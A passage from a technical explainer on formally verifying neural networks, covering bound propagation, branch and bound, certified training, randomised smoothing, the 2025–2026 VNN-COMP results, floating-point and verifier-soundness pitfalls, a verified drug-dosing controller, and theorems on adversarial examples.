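The x cancels, and the limit is exact. This proves that y is below 1.5 without splitting into cases, which intervals could not do. In a larger network, the program works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with one of its two lines, until it has a single weighted sum of the inputs. The maximum of that sum over the input region is easy to calculate.

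The slope α of the lower line can be chosen freely, and the choice can greatly affect how tight the bound is. For the same network, slopes of 1 for the first ReLU and 0 for the second give y ≥ x, so the lower limit is −1. Equal slopes give y ≥ 0, which is exact. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by following a gradient, much as training does. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a true bound, so a poor search makes the bound looser but never false.

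Many verifiers use zonotopes instead. A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared factors, each between −1 and 1. Because the values share factors, zonotopes represent weighted sums exactly and preserve correlations, much as with x above. Each undecided ReLU adds a new factor to cover the error of replacing it with a line, so the descriptions get longer as the network gets deeper.

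### Splitting only where the bounds fail

Linear bounds are often still too loose. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a small example network that shows this:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1

The true maximum is 2. Intervals give a limit of 3. The first ReLU's input is never negative, so only the second needs a line, and the linear bound is

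y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 2.5

A zonotope with the smallest sufficient error term also gives an upper bound of 2.5. Athavale and colleagues allow a larger error for that ReLU and get 3. None of these bounds proves that y stays below 2.2. But the program can split on the second ReLU and check two cases separately. When x₁ is at least x₂, y is 2x₁, and otherwise y is x₁ + x₂. Neither expression can exceed 2, so one split completes the proof.

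Branch and bound applies this idea to networks with thousands of undecided ReLUs. A typical run for an image classifier goes as follows:

1. The program attacks the network. If it finds an altered image in the region that the network misclassifies, the property is false and the run ends.
2. Otherwise it computes bounds. *Veriphi* (2026), which combines attacks with a bound-propagation tool in this order, accepts a proof if the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every other class.
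3. If the bounds are too loose, the program picks an undecided ReLU and creates two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off.
4. It bounds each case again, drops those it can prove and splits the rest. It continues until no case remains, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

Reluplex also avoided most case splits, but the newer methods can often prove a case while many of its ReLUs are still undecided, so they don't have to split it further.

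The bounds should also use the information each split supplies. Suppose the program is computing an upper limit on 2x₁ − x₂ in the case where x₁ is at most x₂. Without that condition, the limit is 2. But x₂ − x₁ is never negative in this case, so adding it cannot make the expression smaller. The sum is x₁, which is at most 1, so 2x₁ − x₂ is also at most 1. The program may add any non-negative multiple β of such a quantity, and β-CROWN searches for the multiple that gives the tightest limit.

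The verifier α,β-CROWN combines all these techniques with several others, including exact optimisation for small networks. Much of its speed comes from graphics processors, which are very fast at the matrix multiplications that make up most of bound propagation and let the program bound many cases at once. Memory then becomes a limit. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain that standard versions of these methods must keep the weights and bound coefficients on a single processor. They adapted two techniques from the training of large models to spread the work over several.

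### Training a network to be provable

A developer can also change the network to suit the verifier. Adversarial training underestimates the worst loss, because its search may miss the worst altered image. Certified training uses bounds, which overestimate it:

loss under attack ≤ true worst loss ≤ loss computed from bounds

In 2018, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that plain intervals work well for training networks whose robustness can be proved. During training, the program computes an interval for every class score. It then combines the lowest possible score of the right class with the highest possible scores of the others. It calculates the loss for that combination and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. If this loss is low enough, the intervals already prove that the answer cannot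 change.

A network trained with the loosest bounds available adapts to them, because training reduces the weights that widen the intervals. This training also tends to leave fewer ReLUs undecided, which makes later verification quicker. However, the network must satisfy a stricter condition than robustness requires, which leaves it less freedom to fit the data. Newer methods therefore minimise a weighted average of the two losses in the inequality above, and the developer sets the weight to balance accuracy against provability.

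Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used such a method to train six image classifiers for the 2026 verification competition. Ladner and colleagues report α,β-CROWN's results on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is a collection of 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes.

| Images and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
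|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

An undefended CIFAR-10 network classifies about 95% of ordinary images correctly. Training a network so that it can be verified at a radius of 2/255 lowers that accuracy by about 11 points, and doing so at 8/255 lowers it by about 38. The proofs still cover only some of the images that the network gets right. At 8/255, the standard network classifies 57.19% of unaltered images correctly, but the verifier could certify only 35.49%.

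The leading network on RobustBench has an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%, and 73.71% under known attacks at 8/255. Both figures are far higher than those of the network trained for provability, but 73.71% is an upper estimate and 35.49% is a lower bound. The comparison also somewhat exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by training for provability, since the RobustBench network had 300 million extra training images.

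At 2/255, the verifier's limits prevent developers from learning whether the wide network is more robust than the standard one. The verifier ran out of time on 1,433 of the wide network's images. The wide network's certified accuracy is nearly six points lower than the standard network's, but if all of those images are in fact robust, its true figure is 74.61%, against at most 72.62% for the standard network. The 1,433 unsuccessful attempts alone took more than 16 days of computing.

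### Votes over noisy copies

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) described the standard form of randomised smoothing, a method that avoids bounds. The developer takes any classifier, adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common class. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for each pixel value. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the underlying network.

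Let p be the probability that the network labels a noisy copy "truck", and suppose p is above one half. The vote then stays "truck" for every change to the image whose length is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Length is again the square root of the summed squares, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Φ(t) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

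The proof considers the network for which a given change does the most damage. When an attacker moves the image a distance d in some direction, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The move costs "truck" the most votes if all the "truck" images lie behind a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards it. For the share behind the boundary to be p at the start, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the original image. After the move, the share is

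Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

This share is above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other network with the same p keeps at least that share.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. An attacker limited to this radius could move one colour value across its whole range, or move all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by about 5/255 each. The region therefore contains every change of up to 2/255 per value, the radius in the table above, but not every change of up to 8/255.

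However, the developer has to estimate p by running the network, so the certificate is itself statistical. If the network classifies 99% of 10,000 noisy copies as "truck", the one-sided Hoeffding inequality gives p ≥ 0.978 with 95% confidence, and the radius falls from 1.16 to about 1.0. If it classifies all of 1,000 copies as "truck", the rule of three gives p ≥ 0.997 and a radius of about 1.37. No finite number of runs can justify p = 1, so the radius always has a limit, which grows slowly with the number of runs. Even 10,000 unanimous copies would raise it only to about 1.7.

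The formula for R is proven for every possible change within the radius, but p is estimated by testing. At 95% confidence, up to 5% of the certificates could rest on an overestimated p, which would be 500 images in a test set of 10,000. Cohen and colleagues used 99.9% confidence, which reduces this to 10, but a strictly sound verifier would allow no such errors.

Smoothing works for a network of any size or design, because the program only has to run the network. But it is slow in use, since running the network on 10,000 noisy copies takes 100 seconds at 10 milliseconds per run. The network must also recognise images under heavy noise, since a σ of 0.5 is half the distance from black to white. Less noise makes recognition easier but reduces the radius in proportion.

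### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

Developers of verification tools have compared their programs every year since 2020 at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Seven tools finished the 2025 competition, whose main part had 16 sets of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists α,β-CROWN first and NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, second. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, when there were 13 tools and 24 sets of problems, with 3,373 problems, or "instances", in total. That year, tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

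The table shows five of the 13 tools.

| Tool | Place | Proved | Refuted | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| vibecheck | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that the organisers can use as a baseline. It runs an attack, then computes linear bounds, and stops if neither gives an answer. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Some of the difference may come from special settings for particular problems, but most of it probably comes from branch and bound and its refinements. Ordinary attacks find most counterexamples easily, so the additional work goes into proofs.

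The winner settled 94% of the instances, including the 1,182 in which the property turned out to be false. It proved the property in 59% of all instances. An instance is one network, one property for one region of inputs, and one time limit, so the 94% is not a share of networks verified. In most of the image problems, the region is the neighbourhood of a single picture. Verifying a network's answers on 200 pictures counts as 200 instances and leaves all other pictures unverified.

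The choice of problems also affects the figure. Almost a third of the instances (1,080 of 3,373) come from a single set called safeNLP, which uses two networks, each with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. Other sets are artificial, including one of 3-SAT formulas written as networks, whose answers are known in advance so that the organisers can catch mistakes by the tools. The tool developers vote on which sets enter the main part, and at least half must be in favour. Within some sets, the proposers removed the easiest instances, which lowers the success rate. For the wide CIFAR-10 network above, they chose the ten instances to include three that α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. The instances are not a random sample from any population of real networks, so a margin of error for a test score has no meaning here.

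The tool in second place, vibecheck, is largely the work of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used it to build the tool in two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes and optimised slopes with a branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new". It settled only 56 fewer instances than the winner, which researchers at several universities have developed over many years.

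That description of vibecheck comes from its developers, and Bak also co-wrote the competition report. The counts, though, come from the common evaluation, in which the organisers recorded no incorrect answer for vibecheck. This is encouraging, but the organisers can usually catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The result shows that an AI system can help experts implement known verification methods very well, but not that the system understands the networks it verifies any better than the experts do.

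### Larger models and narrow properties

There is a good case that verification is scaling. Some of the ACAS Xu problems took Reluplex days, but each now has a limit of 116 seconds. The 2026 competition also includes 18 instances for VGG16, the 138-million-parameter classifier for which Huang and colleagues could search only selected changes in 2016. Some of these instances let a single pixel vary, and others let all 150,528 pixel values vary. Several other networks have more than 60 million parameters, and some are transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

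Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty, however, because a huge network can still have few undecided ReLUs if the region is small. One set of problems has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Another has networks with up to 68 million parameters, but only five numbers can vary. In the MetaRoom set, a typical region allows a robot's camera to move by 0.01 millimetres or turn by 0.00025 degrees.

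Transformers are also hard to verify because they multiply values that both depend on the input, and they use the softmax inside the network as well as at the end, so the verifier needs good bounds for more than ReLUs. Interval arithmetic can give loose bounds even for a simple product. If x lies between −1 and 1, it gives x · x a range from −1 to 1, although a square is never negative. The two image transformers in the competition's main transformer set have only two or three layers and no more than 76,000 parameters, and the perturbation radius is 1/255. Their developers replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify.

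Researchers have nevertheless begun to apply these methods to language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses zonotopes for this, and notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the most likely next token in the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 stays the same under small changes. Tokens are discrete, so the changes apply to the numbers that represent them inside the model. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples.

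Those certificates are weaker than proofs. The method multiplies one of its estimates by a safety factor, and with a factor of 1.5 some certificates were false. Raising the factor to 2.0 removed these false certificates but reduced the share of samples certified at that radius from 54% to 40%. The evidence that 2.0 is large enough comes from testing, so a more thorough search might still find a false certificate.

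In September 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen, of the NeuralSAT team, released *ZonoGPT: Towards an Abstract Domain for Verifying Large GPT Models*, which Ladner and colleagues list among the publications behind NeuralSAT. An abstract domain, such as intervals or zonotopes, represents a whole set of values at once. A better one would help verifiers compute bounds for GPT models, but they would still need a specification to check those bounds against. Most available specifications for language models are like those used for GPT-2, which require an answer to stay the same when some numbers change slightly but don't require it to be true or harmless.

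The safeNLP problems come closer to a property people care about, such as recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small network then classifies. For each sentence, the proposers generated variants with the same meaning and took the smallest box containing their lists of numbers. A proof covers every point in the box, but it applies only to the small network, and a new phrasing of the same question may well fall outside the box.

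Global robustness is a more ambitious property that requires robustness around every input at once. Katz and colleagues had proved it only for small networks, and Athavale and colleagues put the previous limit for their version at 15 ReLUs. Their method follows the runs on two nearby inputs together and bounds the difference between them directly, which gives much tighter bounds than bounding each run separately and subtracting. They verified networks with up to 500 ReLUs in one layer or six layers of 50. They reached this size partly by relaxing the requirement, so that two nearby inputs may receive different answers unless the network is highly confident in both. Tools that check robustness around only one input at a time handle networks with thousands of neurons.

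## What a finished proof leaves uncovered (2018 to 2026)

Suppose a verifier proves that a classifier assigns the label "truck" to every picture within 2/255 of one photograph. Anyone who relies on this result also assumes that the pictures in that small region are the ones that matter, that the deployed network computes the same numbers as the mathematical one, and that the verifier has no bugs.

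### Changes that nobody listed

If the truck turns by ten degrees or fog covers it, many pixel values change by far more than 2 steps, and the proof no longer applies. Making the region bigger doesn't help, because a region that allows large independent changes to every pixel also contains pictures of other things. Verification requires a region that contains rotated or foggy trucks and few other images.

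One way to describe such a region is to put a second network in front of the classifier. This second network takes an original image and a few numbers that control a distortion, and produces the distorted image. The verifier treats the two networks as one and varies only those numbers. The 2026 verification competition included 72 problems of this kind, on handwritten digits slanted sideways. Six tools settled all 72, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. The proofs cover the images that the second network can produce within the limits, but they don't show that these images resemble real slanted handwriting.

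Some applications have better specifications. A network that plans the output of power stations should respect the laws of electric circuits, so its developers can ask how badly it could ever violate them. α,β-CROWN, the competition's winner, settled 68 of 69 such problems. Other specifications are precise but weak. For an object detector, the competition required only that at least one of the network's boxes still identify the original object after a small change to the image, so a detector that also reported ten nonexistent pedestrians would pass.

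When a system has few variables, it is sometimes possible to prove something about every state it can be in. In one set of problems, a network labels the states of a controlled machine as safe or unsafe, and the verifier checks two conditions over the whole permitted range. No state labelled safe may break the safety rule, and the controller must never take the machine from a state labelled safe to one that isn't. If both hold, a machine that starts in a state labelled safe will always obey the rule, as long as it moves as the equations predict. These problems have two to six variables, and three tools settled all twelve problems, six of them by finding counterexamples.

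For image classifiers, the closest equivalent is global robustness, but it needs exceptions. Any classifier that gives more than one answer has a boundary where its answer changes, and inputs on either side of that boundary can be extremely close together. Athavale and colleagues therefore make an exception for low-confidence answers. A network can still meet this standard while confidently misclassifying an input, as long as it gives the input's neighbours the same wrong answer.

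According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's old format for stating properties could not express a property that involves two networks, or two runs of one network. Some developers worked around the format's limits by building part of the property into the network itself. A new version, released in 2026, removes this restriction, but people still have to decide which properties to specify.

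### Rounded numbers

Most proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic. Computers usually store each of a network's numbers in 32 bits and round after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In this format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. A program that adds 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracts 16,777,216 gets 0, while one that subtracts first gets 1.

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a common substitute for S-shaped functions that take more computation:

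SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

In exact arithmetic, this function never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the second input gives a sum just above 16, where 32-bit numbers are spaced farther apart. The sum rounds up, so the fraction comes out slightly too small.

An error of that size matters only when a proof has almost no margin, but an attacker can look for such proofs. Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for them in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They adjusted the brightness of test images until a complete verifier could only just declare the network robust, then searched near the edge of the permitted region. They found altered images that the running network misclassified, although the verifier had reported that none existed. They also constructed a network that made an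 incomplete verifier give wrong results.

A verifier can keep its own bounds valid by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, though this makes them looser. PyRAT's developers say that their tool, which placed third in 2026, handles rounding soundly on ordinary processors. Rounding in the deployed network is harder to account for because it depends on details such as the order of additions, which the usual file formats for networks don't record.

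Manino and colleagues therefore tried verifying the program code that runs the network. They tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small programs, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answer for each program in advance. For some functions, they had found it by trying all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values of a single 32-bit input. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

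Rounding also affects counterexamples. To allow for it, earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if its input was slightly outside the stated region. One tool could therefore correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, the input must be strictly inside the region, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the property only when they allow an error of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't use it to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the reference software also rounds.

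### Errors in the verifier

Running the network on a claimed counterexample shows whether it is real, but a false proof can go unnoticed if nobody knows the right answer. *SoundnessBench* (2024) therefore tests verifiers on 206 counterexamples deliberately hidden in 26 networks. The networks were trained to give wrong outputs at chosen points and correct, stable outputs almost everywhere else, so that ordinary attacks would miss the errors. A verifier that claims to prove a property with a known counterexample must have a bug, and the test exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou (the successor to Reluplex) and NeuralSAT. The α,β-CROWN team later proposed a version for the competition. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every problem in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug.

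In 2026 the organisers recorded 1,135 incorrect results, a total that combines false proofs with claimed counterexamples that were missing or invalid. Agate, a new tool, accounts for 955 of them. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid, and the organisers credited it with no valid ones. Seven other tools account for the remaining 180, including 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and 1 for α,β-CROWN. The published totals don't show how many of these were false proofs.

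A tool without penalties can also be unsound. One entrant, SobolBox, tries many inputs and searches for extreme outputs. Its developer calls its reports that a property holds "high-confidence but unsound", yet the competition counted 204 of them as proofs. Another tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 problems about image transformers, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN, and received no penalty. ACT may be better at these problems, but the benchmark's proposers had removed most instances with known counterexamples and warn that the set may not reveal an unsound verifier.

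### Proofs that another program can check

Instead of trusting the verifier, developers can require it to write out its proof, called a certificate, for a simpler program to check. The small network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, shows how this works. The claim is that y is always below 1.5, so the certificate has to show that y ≥ 1.5 is impossible:

1. Split the inputs into x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, which together cover everything.
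2. If x ≤ 0, then y = −x, so x + y = 0. Both y − 1.5 and x + 1 would have to be at least 0, and so would their sum, x + y − 0.5. But that sum is −0.5, a contradiction.
3. If x ≥ 0, then y = x. Both y − 1.5 and 1 − x would have to be at least 0, but they also add up to −0.5.

A checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the sums are right. It can use exact fractions, and its check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the cases or the inequalities. For larger networks, the verifier also lists a multiplier for each inequality. The main drawback is length. Reluplex needed about 550,000 splits for one property of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, and a full certificate would have to cover the case at the end of every branch.

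Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. These proofs would catch most bugs in a verifier, but they would not correct a poor specification. They would also leave the rounding problem unsolved unless the checker modelled the deployed network's arithmetic.

Researchers can also machine-check the mathematics behind a verifier, as Athavale and colleagues did for the core of their method. This rules out errors in the argument they checked, but the program that carries out the method can still have bugs.

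### A drug-dosing controller

Many of these difficulties matter less if engineers verify the system around the network and require very little of the network itself. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Vancomycert* with a controller for vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. Every 12 hours, a network with two hidden layers chooses a dose from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

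Their model treats the body as a single container. After a dose D by mouth, the concentration t hours later is

C(D, t) = (D / V) · kₐ / (kₐ − kₑ) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

V is the volume in which the drug spreads, and kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates it. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls. With illustrative rates of 1 per hour for absorption and 0.1 for elimination, the peak comes after about 2.6 hours, at 77% of D/V. For a given patient, the peak is always a fixed multiple K of the dose. The network therefore has to satisfy only this condition, for every concentration c up to the safe limit S:

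c + K · (dose chosen at c) ≤ S

This is a linear condition on a single run of the network, which Marabou can check. The rest of the argument concerns the body. Suppose the concentration is at most S when a new dose is due. The interval between doses is at least as long as the time to a peak, so all earlier doses are past their peaks and their contribution can only fall. The new dose adds at most K times its size, and the network has kept that amount within the remaining margin below S. The concentration therefore stays at or below S until the next dose, when the same reasoning applies. Sirman and colleagues checked this argument in Rocq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. The proof covers any number of doses, whereas tools that simulate the network and the body together accumulate errors and can look only a limited time ahead.

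This is a stronger kind of result than robustness around one image, but it still depends on several assumptions:

- The body behaves as the equations say. Sirman and colleagues chose the single container for simplicity and note that more accurate models of vancomycin exist. The choice of an oral dose is also odd, since the gut absorbs very little vancomycin, and hospitals normally give it intravenously for severe infections.
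- The network receives the correct concentration. If a sensor reads too low, the network may give too much.
- The formal total counts only the controller's own doses. Any drug already in the blood at the start influences the first dose but is then left out of the sum. The same reasoning would probably still work with the leftover drug included, but the theorem as written does not include it.
- Marabou is right. Its result enters Rocq as an assumption, without a certificate, and Sirman and colleagues warn that a bug in such a solver could invalidate the proof.

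The theorem also covers only overdoses. A controller that gave every patient almost no vancomycin would satisfy it, although too little of the drug can leave an infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients.

This guarantee doesn't require a verified network. A few lines of ordinary code could reduce any dose above (S − c)/K to that value, and the proof would then hold whatever the network did. This is a good reason to verify the surrounding system where possible. However, it works only because the equations turn "safe" into a maximum dose, and nobody has a similar formula for whether a photograph shows a truck.

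### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach for AI in general. Christian Szegedy, a co-author, led the 2013 work on adversarial examples. A guaranteed safe system would have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. The proof may concern probabilities, and the proposal ranks levels of rigour for each component instead of demanding perfection.

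In the small example of the dosing controller, the world model is the equation for the drug, the specification is the limit S, and Marabou and Rocq together act as the verifier, though without a full certificate. A general-purpose AI system would need a world model that covers much more, possibly including how people respond to what the system tells them.

A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only to the extent that its model of the world is accurate. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that the most worrying threats involve systems such as human bodies and societies, which nobody can model in enough detail for a strong guarantee. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and that data is often impossible to collect. Supporters of formal verification hope that advanced AI will help build the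 models, but Dickson expects this help to come too late to prevent these threats.

These objections do not rule out narrower guarantees. A model can be useful without being exact if its errors are on the safe side, for example by always overestimating the drug concentration. Engineers then need evidence for that one claim rather than a complete simulation of the patient. This seems feasible for machines with a few measurable variables and well-known physics. It seems much harder for a requirement such as "do not help anyone build a weapon", because the effect of an answer depends on who reads it and what they already know.

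In 2026 guaranteed safe AI is still mainly a research programme. Similar proofs exist for narrow controllers, including the dosing network and earlier work on aircraft collision avoidance that Sirman and colleagues describe. These proofs are far from a guarantee for a general-purpose assistant.

### Cheaper proofs of ordinary software

Supporters of the proposal can point out that proofs have become much faster to produce. According to Lean (2026), the organisation behind a widely used proof-checking program, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified a safety component of Move, a programming language for financial contracts, in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the routine work on the 39,000 lines of proof, but new proof strategies still required human insight. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's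 Last Theorem* reports that a team of AI agents produced a complete Lean proof of the theorem in a little under two weeks.

After the Fermat proof, a separate program compared the statement the agents had proved with the version in Lean's standard mathematical library and confirmed that it was the right one. This was possible because mathematicians already agree on what the theorem states. A trained classifier has no agreed statement to compare with. An AI system could propose one, but someone would have to judge whether it describes trucks correctly, and the only evidence would be more labelled examples.

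In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) describes a related problem in ordinary software. A machine can check a proof, but people still have to check the definitions, the model of the computer and the proof checker. When proofs were rare, experts examined these carefully, and verified programs still had bugs. Keles thinks AI may have increased the volume of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, far more than experts can review. He recommends replacing the phrase "formally verified" with a statement of which properties the proof establishes and under what assumptions.

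Proofs that take less work to produce can still help with systems that contain networks, because they make it more practical to verify the code around a network, such as a dose limiter or a program that checks certificates.

### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation regulators have had to decide what evidence to accept for components that nobody can fully specify. In its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and provide evidence that the trained model generalises and remains stable. That evidence can include formal proofs as well as tests. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more detailed rules.

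Collins Aerospace, a manufacturer of aircraft systems, contributed a realistic example to the verification competition. Its networks estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical part from sensor readings taken during flight. The company wrote three kinds of property:

- Robustness: if 2 to 16 of the readings change by 5% to 40%, the estimate must stay within set limits.
- Monotonicity: if certain readings move in one direction, the estimate must move consistently too.
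- If-then rules: if the readings are within given ranges, the estimate must be within an expected range.

In 2026 seven tools resolved all 62 problems in this set, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. The robustness and monotonicity properties apply only near particular recorded readings. The if-then rules cover wider ranges and are closer to what a maintenance engineer would want to know, but none of the three shows that an estimate is correct. To show that, the developer still needs data from real parts that wore out. The 2024 guidance covers only systems that assist people or work alongside them, which limits how much depends on the answer, and it leaves more autonomous systems for later.

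## Theorems on the limits of verification (2018 to 2026)

Better tools and specifications might remove many of the obstacles that verifiers meet in practice. Since 2018, researchers have published theorems meant to show that others are permanent. Some theorems concern the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, some concern the computation that a task requires, and some come from logic. Their assumptions differ greatly, and a few of the boldest claims depend on assumptions that are false for a trained network.

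### Errors close to typical inputs

On a globe of radius 1, the northern hemisphere plus a strip 0.1 wide south of the equator covers 55% of the surface. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the same strip covers nearly all of the southern hemisphere too. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, build on a known formula for this. If a region covers at least half of a sphere in n dimensions, the share of the sphere that lies within a distance ε of the region is at least

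1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

If a region covers at least half of the unit sphere in n dimensions, almost every point on the sphere is within a distance ε of it when n is large enough. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, this holds for all but about one point in 7 million, whatever the region's shape. So if a classifier labels at least half of the sphere something other than "truck", almost every point on the sphere is within 0.1 of a point with a non-truck label.

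A similar result holds when errors cover far less than half of the space, as a good classifier's do. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. One network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. A gradient search restricted to the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

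Gilmer and colleagues proved that for any model with error rate μ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse bell-curve function also used in randomised smoothing. With 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in 10 million gives 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the distance.

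The theorem applies only to models that make some errors, so it does not show that errors are inevitable. Gilmer and colleagues trained a model with no errors, a network that squares its internal values instead of applying ReLUs, on an unlimited supply of data. Trained on only a million examples, the same network again passed a test of 20 million points, but most of its 500 key coefficients were outside the range that perfect accuracy requires. The deviations averaged out on typical inputs, but an attacker could pick inputs on which they didn't.

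### A worked case with random noise

The same geometry applies to a photograph with random noise. ImageNet pictures are commonly sized at 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 colour values. Suppose someone adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Suppose also that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat.

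If 1% of the noisy copies cross a flat boundary, that boundary is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the original picture, according to the formula from randomised smoothing. A typical noisy copy is much farther away. Each value adds about 0.01 to the squared distance, so the distance is the square root of 1,505, or about 39.

The nearest error is therefore about 170 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Random noise rarely reaches it because almost all of the noise is parallel to the boundary. An attacker who knows the right direction needs a change of only 0.23. Spread evenly, that is about 0.0006 per value, which is less than one of the 255 steps.

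Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, did this calculation for CIFAR-10, where the typical noisy copy is 5.54 away and the boundary is still at 0.23. They also measured real networks, whose boundaries are not flat, and found that most distances were close to those predicted for a flat boundary. For a picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle". With a flat boundary, the nearest poodle error would have been 0.246 away, and an attack found one at 0.189. Another attack found an error of a different class only 0.024 away, so the prediction for one wrong class can greatly overstate a picture's distance from the nearest error.

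Ford and colleagues use a theorem about the noisy copies that applies to boundaries of any shape. If 1% of the copies are errors, at least half of all the copies lie within 0.23 of an error. The theorem requires no assumption about the model, but it does not cover the clean picture at the centre.

### Do photographs meet the assumptions?

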